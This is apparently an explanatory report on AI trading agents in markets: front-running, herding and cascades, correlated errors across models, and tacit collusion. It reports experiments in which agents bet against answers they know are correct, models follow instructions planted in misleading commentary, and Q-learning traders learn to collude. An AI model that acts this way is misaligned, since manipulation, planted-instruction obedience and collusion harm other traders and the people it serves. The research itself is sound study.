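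| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 | Bots outrun orders they see in a public queue |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 | Auctions that show orders to outside bidders |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 | A software fault, and predictable victims |
| Arbitrum and Monad | None found | None | None | None found |

These figures are the attackers' profits, the nearest available measure of what victims lost. On Solana, the average attack earned about $14 before fees, so few victims would have noticed. About 12% of attacks on Solana lost money even before fees, compared with about 1% of attacks on Ethereum's public queue. Attackers who target protected orders have less control over what executes between their two trades.

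The Ethereum auctions are meant to protect users, but they can also leak information about their trades. The operator sends details of a waiting transaction to outside bidders, who compete to trade directly behind it and return part of their profit to the user. The rules forbid trading ahead, but a bidder that has seen enough of the transaction may be able to trade ahead through another channel. One operator, MEVBlocker, therefore mixes in decoy transactions and removes the user's price limit, the number B needed for its riskless trade above. Private transactions can also leak by accident. When the network discarded a block it had already broadcast, the transactions inside became readable before they executed again. Heimbach and colleagues trace a further 2,576 attacks to such blocks.

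On the Base blockchain, some attackers didn't need to see pending orders because their victims traded so predictably. AI agents could have the same weakness if they trade at fixed intervals or follow a known spending rule, even if nobody reads their logs.

The study covers token swaps by both people and software, and doesn't identify which victims were AI agents. Its amounts can't be applied to the order books of Polymarket or Kalshi. For US stocks, Yang and Zhu estimate that back-runners could earn between 0.05% and 0.30% of the value of retail trading, or billions of dollars a year, by using information about retail orders. The estimate comes from fitting their model to plausible market conditions, not from observed profits.

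### Copying in public trading contests

The models in Alpha Arena's first season had little opportunity to copy one another, though it should be a good place to look for copying because it publishes the models' reasoning and every trade is public on Hyperliquid. Six models received $10,000 each and made a decision every two or three minutes. Nof1's sample prompts contain market data and the model's own account but nothing about its rivals, and the models had no access to news. They could learn about one another only through prices, which accounts of this size barely move.

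In the next season, in late 2025, eight models traded tokens linked to American technology shares in four contests with different rules. In one, "Situational Awareness", each model could see its rivals' account values and rankings in real time, according to a review on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). The review doesn't mention access to rivals' positions. Grok 4.20 gained 34.6% in this contest and 12.1% across all four, which implies an average of about 4.6% in the other three. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

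This is weak evidence that seeing rivals helps. Each model had only one two-week run under each set of rules, and the review notes that Grok may have traded less because of either the rankings or market conditions, with no way to tell which. A model could in principle infer a rival's position from its account value, though there is no report of a model doing this. For example, if a rival's account rises by 2% whenever Nvidia rises by 1%, the rival probably has a Nvidia position worth twice its account value.

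The public could have copied the models but had little reason to, because only six of the 32 results in the contest's second season were profitable, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). An operator with a profitable agent would have good reason not to publish the agent's reasoning. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital, quoted in the report, expects that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while".

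Barton and colleagues' first group of agents is larger and shows more obvious crowding. Over 21 days in early 2026, 3,505 accounts traded twelve cryptocurrency tokens with their users' money, and their portfolios became more alike. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour. Of 82 launch-day buyers that still held it when the researchers checked, 89% were losing money.

This could be copying, but every account ran on the same model, which might have made the same choice thousands of times without seeing the other accounts. The information the software displays can also affect what agents choose. In the second group, the prompt listed the three tokens that had risen most, and agents chose the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed.

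### How informed traders hide, and what it costs the market

Traders who know something valuable have long faced this problem, and economists have studied several ways of hiding. The simplest is to trade less at a time. In Kyle's 1985 model, Aldridge explains, an informed trader hides its orders among those of "noise traders", who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The market maker sees only the total and sets the price from it:

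price = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the opening price, x is the informed trader's order and u is the noise traders' combined order, which averages zero. λ, which economists now call "Kyle's lambda" (*ForesightFlow*, 2026), measures how far each unit of orders moves the price.

If the asset is worth v, the informed trader expects to make x(v − p₀ − λx), which is highest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). An order of that size moves the price only halfway to v on average. With an opening price of 0.50 and a value of 0.70, the order would move the price to about 0.60. This differs from the LMSR example because all the shares in Kyle's market trade at the same price, so buying more makes the whole order more expensive. With more rounds of trading, the trader spreads its purchases across them.

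When a trader splits a buy order, the price stays too low until the trader has finished buying. In an LMSR market, splitting an order doesn't by itself change the total cost. It saves money only if other traders push the price back down between purchases, and it gives back-runners time to act. Regular splitting is also easy to spot. Yang and Zhu cite work by Sağlam, who found that large orders cost more to execute when brokers split them into pieces of regular size or at regular intervals.

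A trader can make the pieces of its order harder to interpret by randomizing their size. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001) extended Kyle's model to an insider who must disclose each trade after making it, much as Polymarket's blockchain discloses trades. If the insider always bought in strict proportion to what it knew, the first disclosure would reveal all its information and leave no profit for later. Yang and Zhu explain that the insider therefore adds a random amount to its first order, so that others can't tell how much of it reflects information. This reduces the insider's profit somewhat, because it sometimes buys too much or too little.

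In that model, disclosure still makes prices more accurate and trading cheaper in every period than they would be without it. Buffa (2013) found that the benefit can disappear when the insider is risk-averse, because the insider then trades less on what it knows.

Yang and Zhu (2020) study private leaks, where only the back-runners receive a signal about the informed traders' orders. Informed traders should randomise their orders once these signals are accurate enough, and the required accuracy falls as the number of back-runners grows. With ten back-runners, informed traders should randomise even if the error in each signal is about as large as all the noise trading in the market. If there are many back-runners, better signals can even reduce the back-runners' profits, because informed traders respond by doing more to hide their orders. An earlier version of the paper, *Back-Running* (Yang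 and Zhu, 2016), concluded that back-running delays price discovery, but the more general 2020 model gives mixed results for market quality.

Language models may not split their orders or add random delays on their own, given how poorly Galanis's agents planned their disclosures. But their operators can build both into the software that submits the trades.

In a parimutuel pool, an informed agent can hide what it knows by waiting to bet. In an analysis by the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen, a bettor with private information gains by betting late, when others can no longer react, while one that relies on public information has a reason to bet early, before other bets worsen the odds. Suppose a pool without fees holds 500 on Yes and 500 on No, and an agent that puts Yes at 70% stakes 100 on it. Its expected profit is 28.3 if it bets in the last second and nobody follows, but 13.8 if it bets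 early and followers add 200 to Yes.

The pool's odds then reflect little of what informed agents know until betting closes, when it is too late for anyone to use them. Late bettors also can't see one another's bets. If ten agents with the same 70% estimate each stake 100 on Yes at the last moment, a winning Yes bet returns only 1.33 per unit staked, and each agent has an expected loss of 6.7.

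## When agents agree, are they copying or making the same mistakes?

The ten late bettors in the last example lose money by agreeing, although none of them has seen another's bet. Ten agents may contribute little more information than one, whether they copy one another or make the same errors separately. The difference still matters to market designers, because hiding agents from one another stops copying but doesn't correct shared errors.

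### How a wrong cascade starts

In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people can all make the same mistake by copying one another. An information cascade begins when earlier choices outweigh any single private signal, so everyone who comes later makes the same choice regardless of their own signal.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and agents take turns buying or selling it at a fixed price of 50. Each agent can see what earlier agents chose and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

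Agent 1 gets a good signal, puts the probability of 100 at 0.70, and buys. Agent 2 also gets a good signal and buys. Anyone watching can infer both signals, which together raise the probability to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. Agent 3 gets a bad signal, which cancels one of the good ones and brings its estimate back to 0.70, so it still buys. Agent 4 learns nothing from that purchase, because agent 3 would have bought with either signal. Agent 4 and every agent after it are therefore in the same position as agent 3.

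Suppose the asset is really worth 0. The first two agents both get the wrong signal with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both get the right one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two agents start over. The probability that the cascade goes the wrong way is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

A majority vote of 11 agents with independent signals would be wrong only about 8% of the time, and a larger vote would be wrong less often. The cascade is wrong 16% of the time whether ten agents join it or ten thousand, so it is about as accurate as a majority vote of five. Each agent still has good reason to join, since it will be right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% if it relied on its own signal. The cascade harms people who treat the long run of purchases as strong evidence.

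This calculation assumes that the early buyers had separate signals. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) studies what happens when some of them rely on the same AI forecast. Runs of identical choices become more likely, which helps a cascade form, but each choice is weaker evidence. If agents 1 and 2 had both followed one forecast, their purchases would count as a single good signal. Agent 3's bad signal would balance it, and agent 3 would sell. This protects against a cascade only if agent 3 knows or suspects that the others shared a source.

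### Why moving prices weaken cascades

Avery and Zemsky (1998) replaced the fixed price with a market maker who adjusts it after each trade. In the same example, the price rises to 70 after agent 1 buys and to 84.5 after agent 2 buys. Agent 3, with its bad signal, still values the asset at 70, which is now below the price, so it sells. With a good signal, it would have valued the asset at 92.7 and bought. Every trade therefore still reveals a signal, so no cascade can start.

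Herding can return if the price reacts too little to each trade. In Avery and Zemsky's model, this happens when the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news to trade on. Hansen and Lee (2025) later used the model to test whether AI agents herd in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. An expanded draft (Hansen and Lee, 2026) describes a version with a 15% chance of news, and if there is news, 95% of traders receive a signal about it.

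The market maker therefore estimates only about a 14% chance that any given trade reflects a signal, and two purchases raise its price only from 50 to 57.9. A trader that has received a signal knows that there is news and that the earlier buyers almost certainly had signals too. Even if its own signal is bad, it values the asset at 68.6 and should buy. This kind of herding is temporary, because the price keeps rising slowly until private signals matter again.

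Traders in a prediction market know that the event will be decided, so this uncertainty is mostly absent. But the price under an LMSR moves only as far as agents' trades push it. Suppose each agent has $100 and follows Begin and colleagues' cautious spending rule. Agent 1 stops buying at 0.59. If agent 2 infers agent 1's signal, it becomes 0.845 confident and buys until the price reaches 0.68. Agent 3 gets a signal against the event but still puts the probability at 0.70, which is above the price, so it should buy too. Cautious trading can therefore make herding profitable even when every trade moves the price.

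### Do language-model traders herd?

Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each agent saw the price and the earlier trades, then stated what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one. Comparing the two answers shows directly whether the signal affects the decision. The table gives the average for the four models.

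| Decision | Humans, news certain | AI agents, news certain | Humans, news uncertain | AI agents, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade with either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Doesn't trade with either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
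| Trades against its signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded in either version. When they made the same trade regardless of their signal, they always traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions when news was certain and 6% when it was not.

The agents avoided herding largely because they ignored what the others had done. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if nobody else had traded. In one market with uncertain news, four of the six earlier decisions were purchases and one was a sale, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 would have bought with a good signal and sold with a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so Claude should have bought either way. Herding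 would have been the better choice in about 37% of the AI agents' decisions in the version with uncertain news, but they did not herd in any of them.

The same habit explains the trades against the majority. Once the price rises above 70, an agent that values the asset at 70 or 30 will sell regardless of its signal.

Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50, as in the worked example. The agents followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding was the better choice in about a third of them. A cascade would be very unlikely to start among such agents. Each agent would be right only 70% of the time, but an observer who counted their choices could combine the information from all their separate signals.

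This restraint disappeared when the researchers told the agents when herding would be profitable. With uncertain news, the agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. In simulated markets of 100 trades built from these decisions, the price usually reached the asset's true value faster, but early wrong signals occasionally pushed it almost to the opposite extreme. Firms will presumably tune their trading agents for profit, so the behaviour of untuned models offers limited reassurance. The four models are also old by 2026 standards.

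Other tests found more conformity, at least in some models. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market how many others were using each trading style. Some Qwen agents switched to the majority's style early and on weak evidence, while GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek agents showed no significant herding. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a cascade task and varied how uncertain the information was. The models weighed public and private signals fairly rationally when uncertainty was low, but as it rose, they shifted towards a rule of thumb that favoured conformity.

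The most alarming results come from outside markets. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies systems in which each model's choice becomes an input for the next, and its conclusion is much more pessimistic than Hansen and Lee's. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, examines models that review applications in sequence. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades, but agreement alone can't establish that, because similar models might have reached the same decision independently.

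The type of information the agents see may explain some of the disagreement. Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, so they could fall back on a simple calculation. A model that reads another model's confident written judgement has no such number and may be more likely to defer.

### Errors that agents share without seeing one another

One of Hansen and Lee's variations produced a mass error without any copying. They originally coloured the signals white and blue. When they made red the good signal and green the bad one, against the usual association, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong. It would have sold on good news and bought on bad. Claude 3.7 did not make this mistake, so a market with both models would have fared better than one with only Claude 3.5.

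Begin and colleagues measured how often copies of a model make the same errors. In their main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The agents traded in random order for three rounds per question and kept their winnings, so those that had been right had more money to bet later.

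The researchers marked each of an agent's 50 answers as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between each pair of agents. This correlation, ρ, is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. It averaged 0.70. For two agents that are each wrong 30% of the time, this means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 79% of the time, compared with 30% if their errors were independent.

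A standard formula from survey sampling converts the correlation into an effective number of forecasters. If each agent's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of N agents' errors has variance:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

For independent agents, the variance would be σ²/N. The number of independent agents that would give the same variance as the correlated group is therefore:

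N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, N_eff is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding agents barely helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.43 here. Begin and colleagues tested this with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. The measured N_eff stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was right on 66.0% to 69.6% of questions, with no upward trend.

A single agent was right 70.2% of the time. Begin and colleagues emphasise that the ten-agent market did worse, at 67.6%, but the 2.6-point gap is within the market's 5.2-point margin of error. The results are better evidence that the nine extra copies added nothing than that they did harm.

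### What preference training does

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to a late stage of training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text. They usually then fine-tune it to imitate example answers, and then use preference optimisation to train it to favour the kinds of answers that people or an automated grader prefer. To isolate the effect of preference optimisation, the researchers compared published versions of the same models from before and after it.

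| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9%, 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3%, 58.8% |

The Princeton comparison shows the largest change, but its starting model was barely better than guessing. Errors from near-random guessing will be weakly correlated, so the two Tulu comparisons are more informative. Further training that rewarded answers that software could check made little difference to the smaller Tulu model.

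These comparisons are between copies of one model, so they partly measure how consistently that model repeats itself. A model that always gave the same answer to a question would have a correlation of 1 with its copies, however accurate it was. Raising the temperature, which controls how random each answer is, from 0.3 to 1.0 had a similarly large effect, cutting the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. The experiments support the claim that preference training makes copies of a model more alike. They don't test whether it makes different companies' models more alike, which would be a bigger problem for a market that mixes them.

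### How much variety helps

The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The comparison used Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 1.4 at 0.68.

It also assumes that all ten agents use different models. If five use Llama and five use Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs still share a model, and the study's average correlations imply an N_eff of about 1.8. Begin and colleagues report about 2.3 for a mix of Llama and Qwen, so errors may overlap less between those two models than between other pairs of models.

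Telling copies of Llama to adopt different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also reduced the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44, without reducing accuracy. Setting the agents to different temperatures had much the same effect on correlation, but accuracy was about four points lower.

Begin and colleagues also tested agents told to work out the right answer and bet against it. With two honest agents and eight of these adversaries, the market was right 55.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.2% when adversaries skipped any bet where the correct answer was already priced above 0.65, as it was for 46% of their bets. The researchers say adversaries "self-deter" because overturning a firm consensus is expensive. In their market, pushing a price of 0.80 back to 0.50 costs $47, which an adversary with $100 could afford but would expect to lose.

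However, the software made this choice for the adversaries, using the correct answer, which a real adversary might not know. The rule may also have removed mainly harmful bets. An adversary that gets a hard question wrong and bets against its own answer supports the truth, and the rule leaves many of those bets in place. This would help explain why the market did better than a single honest agent.

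In the same study, debate was more vulnerable than the market to a hostile majority. Agents in a debate read one another's arguments before giving a final answer, which helped when most of the arguments were honest but hurt when most weren't. With nine honest agents and one adversary, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With one honest agent and nine adversaries, debate's accuracy fell to 44.0% and the market's to 59.6%.

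The exact figures may not apply to real trading. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are likely to have, and their stated confidence was usually between 0.9 and 1.0 regardless of accuracy. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions that models tend to absorb from the same texts, which may inflate the correlation, and some models may have seen its questions in training. The formula for N_eff is also only a proxy, because it assumes equal correlations and a simple average, whereas a market gives more weight to agents with more money.

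### When every agent reads the same commentary

Better models may make fewer errors, but Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that these models may also behave more alike. The researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied recent price movements, analysts' views and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. They estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to that gap and removed that part. They then measured the correlation between the remaining parts for each pair of models.

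The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The average correlation implies that even a very large group of such models would have about half the variance of a single model, so for this part of their behaviour the group is equivalent to only about two independent traders. The evidence on capability is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because the pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs.

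This is consistent with Begin and colleagues' finding that mixing models helps. They compared copies of one model with a mix of different models, while Ross and colleagues compared different models that sometimes shared a developer. Replacing a copy with another company's model may add variety, but not necessarily much.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside noise traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Each agent received a reasonably accurate estimate of this value. As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they were mostly right at the same time.

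In the next test, every agent also read eight pieces of commentary each round. All eight claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. The share of trades that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with harmless commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, with the misleading commentary.

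The agents didn't need to see one another to make this error, and using different models would not necessarily have prevented it, because all three models were misled. But the commentary was unanimous and included an instruction, which made the test harsh. The results therefore partly reflect how readily models follow text in their prompts. The researchers ran each condition only three times, with copies of one model in each market, and had no human traders for comparison.

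### Warnings from central banks

Financial authorities worry about the same problem on a larger scale. According to CNA, the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England have all warned that reliance on common AI models could make markets move together and amplify stress. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has described an emerging "monoculture" in which firms lose any financial incentive to use alternative models. Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* reports that economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned in July 2025 that AI-driven retail investing could fuel herding and liquidity crises.

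In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make the argument with a mathematical model. Lee also co-wrote the herding study. In the model, a fault in a shared foundation model affects all the agents built on it at once, and adding agents can't reduce the resulting risk below a certain minimum. That minimum is higher when agents defer to one another, particularly if they defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this risk. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows how such a crisis could happen but not how likely it is.

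The Bank of England's committee judged in April 2026 that the financial system's use of advanced AI did not yet pose a systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. CNA's commentator, a hydrologist who built his own trading agent, objects that the committee is watching regulated firms, while thousands of individuals may be building agents on the same few models.

### How to tell copying from shared errors

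The most direct test is to give the same agents the same questions twice, once with their rivals' forecasts and trades visible and once with them hidden. The correlation between the agents' errors when rivals are hidden measures the mistakes they share anyway. Any increase when rivals are visible is the effect of seeing them. For example, if ten agents had a correlation of 0.40 when hidden and 0.70 when visible, hiding them would raise the effective number of independent agents from 1.4 to 2.2. The number would still be well below ten because hiding rivals can't remove the errors they share anyway.

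The hidden condition must also hide the market price, because agents can infer rivals' views from the price. The model versions, instructions and news must be the same in both conditions, and researchers should assign questions to conditions at random.

Begin and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this comparison. Copies of Llama had an error correlation of 0.59 when they answered separately, without a market, and about 0.60 to 0.70 in markets where they could see the price. That is equivalent to 1.6 effective forecasters in isolation and between 1.4 and 1.6 in the market, so hiding the price would have helped very little. The researchers didn't design these runs for this comparison, and agents that learn more from prices might show a larger difference.

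In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents paper accounts of $100,000 each and had them trade American shares at live prices for seven trading days in October 2026. Each group of ten agents ran on one model, either Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each model, four groups could communicate through message boards or shared notes, and one group worked in isolation for comparison.

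All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that could not see any other agent. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Anyone who saw only the trades would probably have suspected copying or a secret agreement.

Communication made agents' holdings more alike in some groups but not others. Pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents had on average 14% of their money in the same holdings, excluding a fund that tracks the whole market. In DeepSeek groups that could communicate, the overlap was between 30% and 40%. For Grok, it rose from 8% in isolation to between 20% and 44% on message boards. It was only 11% when Grok agents could read one another's notes, and several of them avoided their peers' holdings because they considered them crowded. Opus showed no consistent increase, and the GPT agents held little besides the market fund.

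Each combination of model and communication method had only one group, so some of these differences may be due to chance events early in a group's history. To get better evidence of cause and effect, Fayaz and colleagues used the order in which a queue started the agents each morning, which changed and was unrelated to the agents' earlier results. Some pairs started less than a minute apart, too close for either agent to see the other's new post. In other pairs, the later agent could usually see the earlier agent's post.

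Seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it. But agents that started too close together to read each other's posts still shared a new phrase 14% of the time. Fayaz and colleagues attribute this to identical research results and shared templates. Counting every shared phrase as copying would therefore greatly overestimate how much agents copy.

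The same method found no clear effect on that morning's trades. Pairs in communicating groups placed orders for the same share in the same direction on 21% of mornings, compared with 11% for isolated pairs. But seeing a fresh post accounted for only 2.4 points, with an uncertainty range of −4.1 to 9.3. Influence seems to have worked more slowly. One Opus agent posted a rule for halving its holding in a semiconductor fund if the fund trailed the market by more than 2% in a day while other sectors rose. Five others in its group restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten eventually used it.

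Barton and colleagues' agents rushed into a single token, but showing that they copied one another requires a comparison with instances of their shared model running in isolation. If the isolated instances would have bought the token too, hiding the accounts from one another would have changed nothing. A market operator would instead have to seek variety in the agents' models and sources of information, or pay more for forecasts that add something new. Shared habits can also be profitable, since learning algorithms with the same bias can settle into tacit collusion.

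## Do trading algorithms learn to collude without communicating?

Trading algorithms can learn to collude without communicating in simulated markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), had small learning algorithms trade on the same private information. Each algorithm optimized only its own profit, and none could send messages or had been instructed to cooperate. Yet together they earned more than competing traders would. They did so in two ways, depending on the market, and only one looks like collusion in the usual sense.

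### How Q-learning works

The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. Each algorithm keeps a table with one number, called a Q-value, for every combination of a situation (a state) and an action. The number estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that state. After taking action x in state s, the algorithm earns a profit, sees the next state s′ and updates one cell of the table:

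new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q-value in s′]

Dou and colleagues set the forgetting rate α, which is the weight on the latest experience, to 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profits, to 0.95. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest Q-value (exploitation), but sometimes picks an action at random (exploration). It explores less as training goes on.

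In the main experiments, the state consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. With 10 possible values, 31 price levels and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 cells. No cell records what a rival did, and the algorithm is not given the information that it has rivals.

### What competition and a cartel would look like

The market is a variation on Kyle's model, described earlier. A new asset trades in each period and pays its value at the end of the period. The informed traders all know this value exactly. The paper adds information-insensitive investors to Kyle's informed and noise traders. These investors ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. The market maker sets a price that balances keeping its inventory small with pricing the asset accurately.

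ξ measures how strongly the third group responds to the price. It is 500 in most of the experiments, so each unit the informed traders buy raises the price by about 1/500, or 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1 on average, and traders A and B both learn that it is worth 2 this time. The table leaves out noise, which averages zero.

| Case | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
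| Competition | 166.7 | 166.7 | 1.667 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Cartel | 125 | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A breaks ranks | 187.5 | 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

In the competitive case, neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. A cartel buys less, so the price stays lower and both traders earn more. But if B keeps to the cartel's order, A can earn another 7.8 at B's expense by buying 187.5. Unless something stops them, both should return to the competitive order of 166.7.

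In general, if I traders know the value v, the average value is v̄, and each unit moves the price by λ, the order per trader is:

competition: (v − v̄)/((I + 1)λ)

cartel: (v − v̄)/(2Iλ)

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where actual profits fall between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The score doesn't measure how much more traders earn by colluding. Two traders in a perfect cartel earn only 12.5% more than they would by competing, while nine would earn about 2.8 times as much.

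### What the algorithms earned

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each market and stopped each one when no algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. In the main low-noise market, where noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, two algorithms reached an average Δ of about 0.75. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

As noise increased, the score fell and then rose. The NBER paper reports profits above the competitive level at every noise level it tested. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, describes the same results a little differently, with collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle".

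A Δ score as high as 0.75 is weak evidence that the algorithms learned to cooperate, because two traders choosing at random from the same order sizes would score about 0.68. The algorithms could choose from only 15 sizes, ranging from just below the cartel's order to just above the competitive one. If both traders choose orders exactly halfway between the competitive and cartel sizes, Δ is 0.75.

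A further experiment in the low-noise market is more convincing. When the researchers removed the previous price from the state, so that the algorithms could no longer react to past prices, Δ fell to zero and the same algorithms, with the same menu, learned to compete.

Adding traders generally reduced the score, Δ. With little noise, Δ fell once there were at least four algorithms. With heavy noise, it fell steadily as the number of algorithms rose from two to nine. The results also held when the market maker used Q-learning, when the traders learned at different rates, and over a range of values for α and for how quickly exploration ended.

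Training took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second, that would take roughly eight months to 1,600 years, so no firm could train such an algorithm by trading live. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their algorithms in simulated markets first. But the algorithms in these experiments learned alongside the rivals they would later face. Coordinating with a rival that another firm had trained separately would be harder.

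### Retaliation triggered by the price

The first mechanism resembles the economists Green and Porter's 1984 explanation of price wars among firms that can't observe one another's output. Members of a cartel watch the market price. While it stays within a normal range, they all hold back from competing fully. If it moves too far, they assume someone has cheated and compete fully for a while before holding back again.

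The table above shows why this can work. By cheating on the cartel, A gains 7.8 once. If both traders then compete for two similar periods, A earns 6.9 less in each than it would have in the cartel. Cheating is therefore unprofitable for a trader that gives enough weight to later profits.

Q-learning algorithms can't reason like this, but they reach a similar pattern in stages. Early in training, they all trade at random, and large orders earn more than small ones. They carry this preference into the next stage, when they explore less and mostly choose what has worked so far. They then all place large orders, so the price moves strongly with the news and profits are poor. The Q-values of large orders gradually fall in every state.

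Eventually, in states where the last price moved only moderately with the news, the Q-values of large orders fall below those of small ones, and the algorithms switch to small orders. The next price then also moves moderately, which leads back to the same kind of state, and the good profits raise the Q-values of small orders further. In states that follow a strong price move, large orders still have the highest Q-values. An algorithm that places an unusually large order therefore pushes the market into a state where all the algorithms trade aggressively. Researchers call this punishment, though each algorithm is only choosing the order with the highest Q-value.

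To check for this pattern, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to place a larger order for one period. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The reaction was weaker in the period after that.

They also used an unexpected noise order to move the price without any algorithm cheating. On average, the algorithms didn't react when this order was 0.25% of an algorithm's average order, but they reacted about equally strongly at 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, as they should if they were using a trigger. The paper finds that these reactions closely match a theoretical cartel's. This match is weaker evidence than the threshold, because the researchers chose the cartel's settings partly to match the algorithms.

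This mechanism relies on the price, rather than direct observation, to reveal rivals' trades clearly. That requires low noise, because random orders can otherwise hide a rival's large order. It also requires many information-insensitive investors. Without them, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders then have to keep their orders small to avoid revealing their information, and noise again dominates the price.

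Price triggers dominated only when noise orders were very small, with a standard deviation below about 2.7, while the study's parameters imply that an algorithm's average order was over 100. Random trading is a much larger share of the total in many real markets, so this kind of collusion may be confined to markets with unusually little of it. The same traders must also meet repeatedly, so a series of short contracts on the same question would suit this collusion better than a single prediction market on an election.

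### Bad luck that makes every algorithm cautious

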